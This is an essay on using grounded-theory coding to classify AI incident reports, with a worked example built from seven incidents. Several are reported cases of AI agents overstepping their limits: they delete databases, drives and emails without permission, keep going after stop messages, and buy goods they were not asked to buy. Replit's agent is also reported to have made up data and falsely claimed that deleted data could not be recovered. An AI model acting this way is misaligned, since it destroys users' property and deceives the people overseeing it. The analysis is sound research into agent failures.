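# Grounded-theory coding of AI incident reports: whether failure categories emerge from the data, and whether they fit other systems

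## Grounded theory and AI incident reports

Grounded theory is a method from sociology for building categories, and eventually a theory, out of unstructured material such as interviews, field notes or newspaper articles. The analyst labels small pieces of the material, groups the labels, and keeps revising the groups as more material comes in. Two sociologists, Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, worked the method out in the 1960s while studying how hospitals deal with dying patients. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since taken it up for other kinds of text: written accounts of AI systems going wrong, and the logs that AI agents leave behind. (An agent here is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps, such as running code or sending email.)

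### What Glaser and Strauss proposed

The hospital study came out in 1965 as *Awareness of Dying*, and the book on method, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*, followed in 1967. The second book criticized the usual order of work in sociology, in which a researcher derived a hypothesis from an existing theory and then collected data to test it. Quantitative research had gained so much prestige that many sociologists thought interviews and observation inadequate. Glaser and Strauss wanted to narrow the gap between theory and data, and to show that qualitative work could be careful enough to produce theory of its own. In their method, the researcher starts with data and perhaps a loose question, and develops hypotheses last.

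Grounded theory therefore produces hypotheses that others still have to test. Glaser and Strauss judged a result by whether its concepts fit the events they describe, explain how the people involved handle their main problem, and can be modified when new data arrive. Followers of the method have cared little about reliability in the sense of getting the same measurement every time.

The word "incident" can cause confusion because it has a different meaning in grounded theory, where it is the unit of analysis. Glaser and Strauss used it for any single happening in the data, so one interview could contain dozens of incidents, and a study might compare several hundred. An AI incident is a whole event, such as a car crash, and a news story about it may contain many incidents in Glaser and Strauss's sense.

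### The steps of coding

Suppose an analyst starts with a few incidents involving driverless vehicles. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists incidents added to the AI Incident Database, a public collection, between May and July 2026. They include reports that Waymo robotaxis drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California.

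In *open coding*, the first pass, the analyst reads the text in small pieces, often line by line, and gives each piece a code, which is a short label for what is happening there. The San Antonio story might yield the codes "drives into water" and "current carries car away".

In *constant comparison*, the analyst checks each new passage against those already coded, throughout the analysis, and changes the categories that no longer fit. A category is a group of codes with a definition, properties and criteria for inclusion. After the flood incident, a category called "misses a change in the road" looks reasonable. But the rail tracks in the Phoenix incident had not changed, so the analyst has to widen the category to "drives where cars cannot safely go" or split it in two. Comparing the incidents also brings out a property the analyst would not notice from either one alone, which is how long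 the obstacle has been there. A flood has been there for hours and a railway for years.

While coding, the analyst also writes *memos*, which are notes in any form that record ideas about the codes and their relations as they occur. The analyst later sorts these memos into the written theory. A memo on the flood might read, "Did the car fail to detect the water, or did it detect the water and misjudge the depth? These are different failures, and I can't tell from the story which one happened."

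Open coding breaks the material into fragments, and *axial coding* reconnects them by relating the codes as conditions, actions and consequences. In the San Antonio incident, the condition is a flooded road, the action is driving on, and the consequence is a lost car. The construction-zone incidents share that action but not that consequence.

In *selective coding*, the last pass, the analyst picks one core category, relates the others to it, and stops coding anything unrelated to it. If the core category is "treats an unusable road as usable", the analyst would have to justify including Atherton's report of a Waymo vehicle obstructing an ambulance in Austin, because that road was usable and the problem was the car stopped on it. Some authors call their version of this pass theoretical coding.

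In *theoretical sampling*, the analyst codes data while still collecting it and uses gaps in the emerging theory to decide where to look next. Glaser and Strauss chose hospital wards this way. They started with premature babies and often-comatose neurosurgery patients, who had little awareness of dying. They then moved to intensive care, where death came fast and staff expected it, then to a cancer ward, where it came slowly, and then to an emergency service, where it came without warning. The analyst coding the robotaxi incidents might wonder whether the trouble is peculiar to cars, and turn to delivery robots. Atherton's list includes two that reportedly crashed into Chicago bus shelters in March 2026, one of them after failing to detect glass. Atherton also describes noticing faked election videos from Kosovo and working backwards through local coverage to find earlier ones. That search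 was purposeful, but it wasn't theoretical sampling, because it was meant to fill a gap in an archive, not to develop a theory.

*Saturation* is the point at which further data stop adding new categories or new properties of categories. If the next five construction-zone stories add nothing to what the analyst already has on closed roads, that category is saturated and the analyst can sample elsewhere. No fixed number of cases guarantees saturation. An analyst who reads only about one company's cars may reach it early only because those cars are alike.

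### Three versions of the method

Glaser and Strauss later disagreed over how much structure the analyst may bring to the data, and three main versions of grounded theory are now in use. The most important difference between them for studying AI failures is how they treat axial coding with a set scheme.

Strauss and Juliet Corbin made axial coding a central part of the procedure in their 1990 textbook. Their "coding paradigm" tells the analyst to look for the phenomenon, the conditions behind it, the actions and strategies people use to manage it, and the consequences. Glaser rejected this paradigm. He accepted that an analyst needs some way of relating codes, which he called theoretical codes, but he held that these too must emerge from comparing the data rather than be settled beforehand. Kathy Charmaz, in her 2006 version of grounded theory, regarded axial coding as highly structured and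 made it optional.

A researcher who reports having done "open, axial and selective coding" has thus usually followed Strauss and Corbin, and so started with at least one frame before reading any data. That frame comes from a general model of human action, in which people face a situation and adopt strategies for handling it. To apply it to a robotaxi in a flood, an analyst has to decide whether the "action" belongs to the car, to the passenger, or to the company that sent the car out in bad weather, a question that did not arise in the original model. Two analysts could follow the same procedure, answer this question differently, and end up with different failure modes (categories for the recurring ways in which a system or its use goes wrong).

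### AI incident reports and the public collections

An AI incident report is a free-text account of an event in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Most are news stories. Others are court filings, regulators' notices, company disclosures and, when no better source exists, social media posts. Grounded theorists have always accepted newspaper articles as data, so the method allows such reports, although their writers were not trying to explain a technical failure. Most of the material comes from three public collections, whose editors disagree about what to include.

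The AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is modeled on aviation, where a shared database of accidents and near-accidents helped make air travel safer. AI lacks aviation's clear definitions, so the AIID's editors accept or reject reports under what the site's page *Defining an "AI Incident"* calls a "growing rule set", an approach similar to constant comparison.

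*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. It defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition says "alleged" because the editors do not try to establish whether each claim is true. As a rough causal test, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An event counts as near harm if something outside the system happened to prevent the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power therefore qualifies, while one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The editors normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, forecasts, and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has carried out. If they record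 such cases at all, they list them as "issues".

Atherton and McGregor also distinguish reports, which are source documents, from incident IDs, which are the editors' records of events, each with a summary of about 500 characters. Anyone coding AIID material has to choose between the two. The summaries are short and uniform, but an editor has already decided what happened and what was worth mentioning.

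By the end of July 2026, the incident IDs had reached 1618, and the database's page on *Large language model developers* lists one numbered 1783. The IDs run slightly ahead of the true count because editors merge duplicates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) put the total at 1,460 incidents as of April, and the IDs had reached 1470 by the end of that month. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March, or about four reports per incident.

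AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest one, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reproduces its definition of an incident as a sudden crisis, loss or breakdown that has become publicly known and has caused or could cause harm. The requirement that an incident be publicly known reflects the project's origin in reputational risk. The collection also includes controversies, and it covers ordinary algorithms and automation as well as AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from it and 1,200 from the AIID.

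The third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is much larger, mainly because software compiles it. Until recently it was called the AI Incidents Monitor, and researchers still write AIM. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, write the titles and summaries, and tag the type of harm. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, to critical infrastructure, to rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

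In early October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,100 incidents and hazards. That figure needs care because the monitor applies both categories broadly and lists some events twice. One hazard that month was a speech in Kyoto in which the head of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, warned about superintelligent AI. The AIID's editors would presumably have rejected it, since nothing had happened. The monitor listed North Korea's test of an AI-guided missile as an incident because it carried a threat of injury and escalation. Entries on consecutive days in October concern the same faked video of an Indian film actress, and the OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to appear as a separate event.

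*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that collections with different definitions may capture different types of event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) screened the OECD's records for actual harm, merged duplicates across the OECD, AIID and AIAAIC collections, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. An analyst who samples from one collection is therefore working with incidents already selected by someone else's definition, or by a language model's reading of it.

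### Inductive and deductive coding

Grounded theory is mainly inductive, meaning the analyst develops the categories from reading the material. In deductive coding, the analyst starts with a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and rules for applying them, and sorts the material into those categories. The best-known codebook of this kind for AI incidents comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

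*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework for identifying and classifying AI harm. An event counts as AI harm only if an entity experienced harm or a risk of harm that is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 doesn't qualify, because staff had not applied the brakes after maintenance and the train's AI played no part in the crash. Tangible harms are physical injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The suggested intangible harms are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy.

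CSET adapted this framework into a taxonomy for the AIID. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classified every incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random selection was checked again. The definitions substantially affected the counts. Of the 82 incidents the annotators placed in the information and communication sector, 59 met CSET's definition of AI harm. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

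A delivery robot reportedly failed to detect the glass of a Chicago bus shelter and crashed into it. A CSET annotator would look for an affected entity, a link to the AI and a type of harm, and would probably record property damage. That record is easy to count and to compare with other incidents, but it explains little about why the robot crashed, because the CSET list classifies harms rather than failures. An inductive coder might instead write "does not detect glass" and look for reports involving other transparent obstacles. This may lead to a failure mode, or to a label that fits only this robot in this location.

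A fixed list does not remove judgement either. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress.

The two kinds of coding also overlap, because researchers can derive a codebook from incidents, apply it as a fixed list, and then revise it when new cases don't fit. CSET's annotators applied a fixed list, but Hoffmann and Frase built the framework from the experience of annotating about 100 AIID incidents over a year and from discussions with outside organisations. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify AIID reports, later took ten harm categories from CSET's taxonomy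 and added three: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Hoffmann and Frase had already named psychological harm as a possible addition.

The reverse also happens, when an analyst sets out to code inductively but already has a list of categories in mind. The published table looks much the same either way, so the first question about any set of AI failure categories is whether they came from the reports or from the analyst's existing list. The second is whether they fit other systems. Categories built from robotaxi incidents may describe robotaxis well but be no help in classifying an incident where an agent deletes its user's email. Glaser and Strauss distinguished a substantive theory, which covers one area, from a formal theory, which is meant to hold across many.

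## A worked example: coding seven incident reports

Building a category from real reports shows where an analyst has to make decisions. The coding below is an illustration made for this text. No second coder has checked it, and seven well-known incidents are too few to saturate any category. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes all seven in a taxonomy of 12 failure modes. The coding here starts from the accounts of the people involved, where these exist, rather than from that taxonomy.

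### The incidents

Four of the incidents involve agents that write and run code. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, when it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a "code and action freeze" was in force, which should have prevented any change to the database. Lemkin said the agent then made up reports and user data and told him recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025).

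In November 2025, Google's coding platform Antigravity deleted the entire D: drive of a Greek photographer who was using it to write software for sorting pictures. The Register interviewed him, under the name Tassos M., in *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025).

The third coding agent is Amazon's Kiro. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. According to accounts given to the Financial Times and summarized by Gizmodo, Kiro ran into a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon disputes the story and blames "user error".

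On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. A production database is the live one that customers depend on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too.

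The next two agents did errands. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but it began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and transcribes her screenshot of the exchange. A year earlier Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post had asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, but it bought some. The NZ Herald republished his account.

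The seventh incident is much older and does not involve an agent in today's sense. In November 2017 an Amazon Alexa speaker played loud music in an empty flat near Hamburg until police broke in. It stays out of the coding until the end, as a test.

### Open coding

Three of these accounts are in the first person and detailed enough to code line by line. The table condenses a short passage from each.

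| Incident | What the passage records | Open code |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent meets "a credential mismatch" in staging | hits an obstacle |
| PocketOS | It decides "entirely on its own initiative" to delete a storage volume | treats deletion as a fix |
| PocketOS | It finds an access token in an unrelated file | uses a credential nobody gave it |
| PocketOS | Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete production data | credential allows more than its purpose |
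| PocketOS | "No confirmation step" | nothing asks before the act |
| PocketOS | The backups were on the same volume | backup goes with the original |
| OpenClaw | Yue had asked for suggestions only | asks for advice, not action |
| OpenClaw | The size of the inbox triggered "compaction", which lost her instruction | limit drops out of memory |
| OpenClaw | A comment in the agent's commands reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old" | repeats without a pause |
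| OpenClaw | Yue asks what the agent is doing | person notices during the act |
| OpenClaw | She sends three messages telling it to stop, and the commands continue | stop message has no effect |
| OpenClaw | She runs to her Mac mini | person stops it another way |
| Operator | Fowler asks for the cheapest dozen eggs he can have delivered | asks for advice, not action |
| Operator | He logs in to grocery sites that hold his card details | credential allows more than its purpose |
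| Operator | "I walked away from my computer" | person leaves the agent unattended |
| Operator | No request for confirmation comes | nothing asks before the act |
| Operator | His card company's app reports a purchase | person learns after the act |

Seventeen pieces of text yield 14 codes because three codes recur. One of the three, "credential allows more than its purpose", needed broader wording to fit both cases. Based on Crane's post alone, it would have been "token too powerful", but Fowler had no token. He had typed his passwords into grocery sites without thinking about the credit cards saved there. In both cases, someone granted access for one job and the access also covered another, so the code had to describe that.

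"Stop message has no effect" also replaced an earlier label, "ignores stop", which implies that the model read Yue's messages and carried on. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". Her messages were "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the readers are right, a working stop command existed and she didn't type it. The screenshot doesn't show which explanation is correct, so the code shouldn't assume one.

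The agents' confessions are harder to code. Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. He treats this as "the agent on the record, in writing". The reply alone can't be coded as a cause, because a language model will produce an explanation when asked, whether or not it describes what happened in the model. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and that he could not get his data back. The second statement was false. Vanlightly recounts in a blog post that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered everything. An analyst can use a confession when other evidence supports it. In its apology, for instance, Antigravity blamed a command aimed at the top of the D: drive instead of the project folder, and the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's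 Entire D: Drive* (2026) gives the command, which does target the top of the drive. No such evidence supports the Cursor agent's claim that it guessed, so the claim is left out of the table.

### Comparing the incidents

In both the PocketOS and OpenClaw incidents, an agent deleted things that its user wanted to keep. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and Crane could only find out afterwards. Yue watched the OpenClaw deletion as it happened, sending messages from 6:00 to 6:03 in the evening. Comparing the two incidents brings out a property, when the person learns of the act, which leads to two others: what could have stopped the act and what could undo it.

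| Incident | When the person learned | What could have stopped it | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Afterwards | Nothing on record | The user, with a rollback |
| Antigravity | Afterwards | Nothing on record | A separate backup, for most files |
| Kiro | Not on record | A second engineer's approval | Not on record; the outage lasted about 13 hours |
| PocketOS | Afterwards | A confirmation step | The hosting company, days later |
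| OpenClaw | During the act | Ending the processes on the computer | Not on record |
| Operator | Afterwards, from a card alert | A request for confirmation | Not on record |

The last column began as a yes-or-no question about whether the act could be undone, but the cases differ in who can undo it and how long that takes. Lemkin believed the agent when it said that his data was gone, although Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that covers database changes. Railway, the company that hosted Crane's database, recovered all of it, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. But Crane wrote his post before then, when the newest backup he could restore was three months old, so anyone coding that post alone would write "cannot be undone". Nobody knows whether the emails could be recovered.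 Wang and colleagues describe more than 200 of them as irreversibly deleted, but the command in Yue's screenshot was to "trash" them, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

The Kiro incident is the hard one to code because accounts of the approval step differ. News reports often describe the agent as bypassing a two-person sign-off. According to the Financial Times story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineers involved did not require a second person's approval, as would normally be the case. Amazon adds that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", and that it has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. If peer review became mandatory only afterwards, the agent may have had no formal control to bypass, only a custom that the engineers didn't follow. "Bypasses sign-off" and "nobody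 asks for sign-off" are both short, reasonable codes for this incident, but a coder who chooses the first blames the agent, and one who chooses the second blames the engineers.

If Kiro is provisionally included, the six incidents support a category that might be called *no working stop*. In this category, an agent with a task takes a harmful step outside that task, and the person who set the task has no working way to stop it in time. To include an incident, an analyst needs evidence of the task, the step outside it, and the missing or failed stop.

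### Axial coding with Strauss and Corbin's scheme

Strauss and Corbin's scheme separates three kinds of condition for the phenomenon. Causal conditions lead to it, the context is the particular setting in which it occurs, and intervening conditions are the wider circumstances that help or hinder people in dealing with it.

| Part of the scheme | PocketOS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | A deletion that Crane has no chance to stop | A deletion that Yue sees and can't stop from her phone |
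| Causal conditions | The agent treats deletion as a fix for a credential problem | Her limit on the agent drops out of memory |
| Context | A routine task in staging | A real inbox, much larger than the "toy" one she had tried before |
| Intervening conditions | No confirmation step; backups on the same volume | Only the chat within reach; the agent runs on another computer |
| Actions | Crane alerts Railway within ten minutes, restores an old backup and rebuilds bookings from payment records | Yue sends messages, then runs to the computer and ends the processes |
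| Consequences | Rental firms open on Saturday without three months of bookings | Emails go to the trash |

The Operator incident mostly fits the same scheme. The context is a search that needed Fowler's logins, an intervening condition is that he had left his desk, and the consequence is a charge of $31.43 for eggs priced at $13.19. The causal condition is missing because Fowler could reconstruct which buttons the agent had pressed, but not why it went from finding eggs to buying them.

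Together, the rows suggest a two-part hypothesis. If a person notices while the agent is acting, the damage depends on whether there is a way to stop the agent from outside the conversation. If the person notices afterwards, it depends on whether a copy exists that the agent's command did not reach. Tassos M's case and Lemkin's rollback both support the second part. In Tassos M's case, the command bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover the deleted files, but most of them were also on another drive. Only Yue's case supports the first part, so theoretical sampling would mean looking next for other people who caught an agent in the act.

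The scheme's definitions allow two ways to code the missing confirmation step at Railway. The table lists it as an intervening condition, because it took away Crane's chance to react. It could equally be a causal condition, since a confirmation step might have prevented the deletion.

The other decision, as with the robotaxi in the flood, was whose actions to count. The table counts Crane's and Yue's. If the agent is the actor instead, the phenomenon at PocketOS is the credential mismatch, and the action is the agent's response to it, the deletion. The token becomes the intervening condition that made the deletion possible, and Crane's weekend of repairs moves to the consequences. Every part of the scheme still has an entry, but the analysis is now about access instead of stopping.

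### The Alexa speaker as a test

Oliver Haberstroh was out when his speaker started playing. The Register's *Alexa, please cause the cops to raid my home* (2017) reports that neighbours banged on the door and then called the police, who arrived just over an hour later and kicked the door in. According to PYMNTS's *What Happened When Alexa Partied A Little Too Hard*, the police unplugged the speaker and changed the lock. Haberstroh's key no longer worked when he came home, and he later received a bill for 500 euros, which Amazon offered to pay.

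The sources give different causes. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Alexa AI goes rogue, wakes up neighbourhood with 2am rave* reports that an Amazon support worker told Haberstroh street noise might have set off the speaker, although he lived on the sixth floor and had closed the windows. Amazon's official statement, in The Independent's *Amazon AI speaker throws ‘her own party’ in empty flat*, was that someone had "remotely activated" the speaker and turned up the volume through Haberstroh's music-streaming app. Haberstroh denied using his phone. The device's log showed Spotify starting three minutes after he left the flat, which is hard to reconcile with his memory that he was having a beer in Hamburg at the time. The Register guessed that he had pressed play on his phone and walked out of range. An analyst could therefore code the incident as "hears noise as a command", or as "obeys a command from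 the phone" or "obeys an accidental command", both of which describe a speaker working as it should.

*No working stop* fits this report poorly. The definition requires a task, and Haberstroh says he gave the speaker none. If there was a command, as Amazon says, the speaker did not go beyond it. The third requirement is that a person can't stop the system. Wang and colleagues write that Haberstroh was unable to stop the music from his phone, but his post says only that he had not used the phone to start it. If Amazon was right about the app, he could presumably have used the same app to turn the volume down. He didn't because he didn't know anything was wrong.

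The neighbours did know, but they had no control over the speaker short of calling the police. So the case adds a property that had not emerged from the coding-agent incidents, namely whether the person who notices the problem also holds the controls. Yue noticed the problem and held the controls, but at PocketOS the rental firms' staff could do nothing when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning and the bookings were gone. Crane's post already contained this property, but it became clear only through comparison with the loudspeaker case, which is how Glaser and Strauss intended constant comparison to work.

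Under the revised definition, an automatic system would do something harmful and nobody who notices would have a working way to stop it in time. That covers all seven incidents, but also a car alarm that goes off all night while its owner is on holiday. To include the speaker, the definition had to drop the task and the step outside it, which were the parts specific to agents. The question of undoing the act also loses most of its meaning, because lost sleep can't be restored. The category as first defined therefore doesn't carry over from coding agents to the speaker, although one element of it, the missing stop, does.

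### The same codes in a second grouping

The coding so far has grouped everything by what a person could do: limit the agent beforehand, stop it, or undo the result. An analyst with a background in computer security would probably start from the technical cause, particularly what the agent's credentials allowed. The next table sorts the 14 open codes both ways, without changing any of them.

| Grouping | Category | Open codes |
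|---|---|---|
| What the person could do | Could not limit the agent | asks for advice, not action; uses a credential nobody gave it; credential allows more than its purpose; limit drops out of memory |
| What the person could do | Could not stop it | nothing asks before the act; repeats without a pause; stop message has no effect; person notices during the act; person learns after the act; person leaves the agent unattended; person stops it another way |
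| What the person could do | Could not undo it | backup goes with the original |
| Technical cause | Access wider than the task | asks for advice, not action; uses a credential nobody gave it; credential allows more than its purpose; nothing asks before the act; backup goes with the original |
| Technical cause | Limit exists only as text | limit drops out of memory; stop message has no effect |
| Technical cause | Model chooses badly | hits an obstacle; treats deletion as a fix; repeats without a pause |

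The first grouping leaves out "hits an obstacle" and "treats deletion as a fix", which describe the agent rather than the person. The second leaves out four codes about what the person noticed or did. Neither leaves out enough codes to justify rejecting it.

"Access wider than the task" also fits the agent incidents left out of the table of codes. Antigravity's task concerned one project folder, but its command could reach the whole drive. Replit's agent could still write to the live database during a freeze. Amazon said the engineer working with Kiro had "broader permissions than expected", and employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Yue's agent could trash mail, though its job was to read mail and make suggestions. The speaker incident is the only one that doesn't clearly fit, because nothing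 suggests that Haberstroh's app had more access to the speaker than a music app should.

Crane and Railway disagree about many things, but both describe a token with too much power. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, some tied to a single project or environment. He says Crane's token had access to the whole account because the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". By his description, though, even a project token restricts which project an agent can act in more than it restricts the agent's actions there. A token created to manage the production system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data.

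The two groupings lead to different remedies. For OpenClaw, the remedy under the first is a stop button that works from a phone and does not pass through the conversation. Under the second, it is read-only access to the inbox, so Yue would not have needed to stop the agent. For Antigravity, the remedy under the first is to send deleted files to the Recycle Bin or make the agent ask before deleting, a check that Tassos M had waived by running it in "Turbo mode". Under the second, it is to confine the agent to the project folder.

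The companies' responses divide in a similar way. Railway extended its dashboard's 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its programming interface, and promised to review how customers choose tokens. OpenAI told Fowler that it was working on stricter confirmation requirements. Amazon added a check on access to production and, according to The Decoder, called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That description matches the second grouping and attributes the fault to an engineer's settings instead of the product. Grouping by what the user could do would direct attention to Kiro's design. The AI Incident Database's classification software put the Antigravity incident in a third category, "lack of capability or robustness", which is closest to "model chooses badly".

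Amazon also argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. An earlier case at Railway gives this some support. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer wrote on Railway's forum, in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command that Crane's agent later used. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A 48-hour undo period would have helped this customer, but a narrower credential would not have, because they needed permission to delete a volume and picked the wrong one.

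Fowler's report of the egg purchase supports the opposite conclusion. Operator already had a rule that it must ask before buying anything, but the rule failed because it depended on the agent to follow it. A grocery account with no saved card would have prevented the purchase whatever the agent did. The reports fit both groupings, so they don't settle which one to use. Because the two groupings lead to different remedies, an analyst who publishes only one is also choosing a remedy for the reader.

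## Whether categories emerge from data or are imposed on it

The same 14 codes from the seven incidents were grouped in two ways, by what a person could do and by technical cause, and nothing in the reports favored either grouping. That would be odd if categories simply emerged from the data, as Glaser and Strauss's first book encouraged readers to think. The two men later fell out over what emergence meant. Their disagreement matters to anyone trying to judge a claim that a table of AI failure modes "emerged" from incident reports.

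### The 1967 claim

Glaser and Strauss wrote *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* partly on behalf of junior researchers. They complained that a few "theoretical capitalists" supplied sociology with its ideas while a "proletariat" of students tested them. They wanted students to discover theory in data instead, and believed that theory found this way would fit. *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?* (Kelle, 2005) quotes their most drastic advice, "literally to ignore the literature of theory and fact" on the area under study, so that existing ideas would not contaminate the categories.

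Glaser and Strauss changed the meaning of "coding" more than it now sounds, because they no longer settled the categories beforehand. Kelle explains in *The Development of Categories* that the word came from quantitative research, where a researcher would settle the whole scheme first, then mark each paragraph of a newspaper article, for example, as approving or disapproving of some government action, and count the marks. Howard Becker and Blanche Geer brought the word into qualitative work in 1960, but they still marked their field notes with numbers for topics they had already chosen.

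Their own example comes from the hospital study. Nurses often talked about what other people would lose when a patient died, asking, for instance, what a woman's husband and children would do without her. Glaser and Strauss put such remarks in a category they named "social loss". Comparing the remarks, they noticed that nurses regarded some deaths as a greater loss than others, and that patients whose deaths seemed a greater loss tended to receive better care.

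That relation could have turned out otherwise, which is the best reason to take claims of emergence seriously. But the category's name, "social loss," is a sociologist's phrase. The nurses spoke about a husband and children, and the phrase turns such remarks about particular families into a quantity that can be high or low.

### The objection from prior concepts

The idea that researchers should empty their minds is much older than grounded theory. Kelle traces it to Francis Bacon, who wanted investigators to rid themselves of preconceptions, which he called "idols", before they looked at anything. Few philosophers since Kant have thought this possible. The philosopher Norwood Hanson called seeing "theory-laden", because what people already know about a thing shapes what they see.

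Analysts use prior knowledge to decide which details of an incident report to code. In the story about Google's Antigravity, the user is Greek, takes photographs, wants software to sort them, loses the D drive, and has switched on "Turbo mode". An analyst will code the use of Turbo mode and skip the user's nationality, because she knew before reading the story that settings affect what software does and that a user's nationality generally doesn't.

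Kelle also describes some junior researchers who tried to work without such knowledge. They wanted to approach their material as blank slates and were afraid of structuring it too early, so they coded every marginal event, wrote numerous memos, discussed everything at length, and ended up with more than they could handle. This is one group's recollection, and Kelle adds in his later chapter that they had misunderstood line-by-line coding, which is meant to break the text up, not to find its complete and true meaning. Still, anyone who takes literally the advice about ignoring the literature could easily make the same mistake.

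Glaser and Strauss were aware of the problem. On page 3 of the same book, they write that the researcher "does not approach reality as a tabula rasa" and needs a perspective to see what is relevant. They called this ability *theoretical sensitivity*, which they described as having theoretical insight into one's area of research and being able to make something of that insight. They thought a sociologist should know many categories and hypotheses but not commit to one pet theory.

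For AI incidents, much of this sensitivity is technical. A coder has to know what a credential is to write the code "credential allows more than its purpose". But an engineer might overlook that the neighbours who heard Haberstroh's loudspeaker couldn't turn it off, which a sociologist would probably notice at once.

So the 1967 book advises researchers both to keep prior theory out and to bring plenty of it. Kelle finds no clear rules or practical examples in it for doing both. The information-systems researcher Natalia Levina (2021), however, remembers the book as a remarkably clear guide to working with data and existing theory together, though it may be clearer to readers who already know how to do this.

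The philosophical objection is also weaker than it may seem, because prior concepts limit the questions an analyst can ask but don't determine the answers. An analyst needs the concept of a backup to notice that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its data, but they were on that volume whether or not she had the concept. She could apply the same concept to the Antigravity incident and find that most of the lost files had copies on another drive.

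### Glaser's charge of forcing

In 1992 Glaser self-published a book-length attack on Strauss and Corbin, accusing them of what he called *forcing*, or fitting data to concepts the analyst brought along. He argued that an analyst who looks for conditions, strategies and consequences will find them, whether or not they are what matters in the case. In his view, a grounded theorist should start without a research question, in a state of "abstract wonderment" about what is going on, and need not review the literature on the area.

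The axial coding of the PocketOS incident gives this charge some support. Every part of the scheme had an entry whether the actor was Crane or the agent, even though changing the actor changed what the analysis was about. A full table is therefore poor evidence that the scheme suits the case.

Glaser also had a scheme, which weakens his position. Researchers needed to have his theoretical codes at hand before they started, and *Theoretical Sensitivity* (1978) gives long lists of these codes, none of them drawn from data, in groups he called *coding families*. The "degree family" includes limit, range and extent, and the "cultural family" includes norms, values and beliefs. Another family covers causes, contexts, conditions and consequences, which is most of what Strauss and Corbin later asked analysts to look for.

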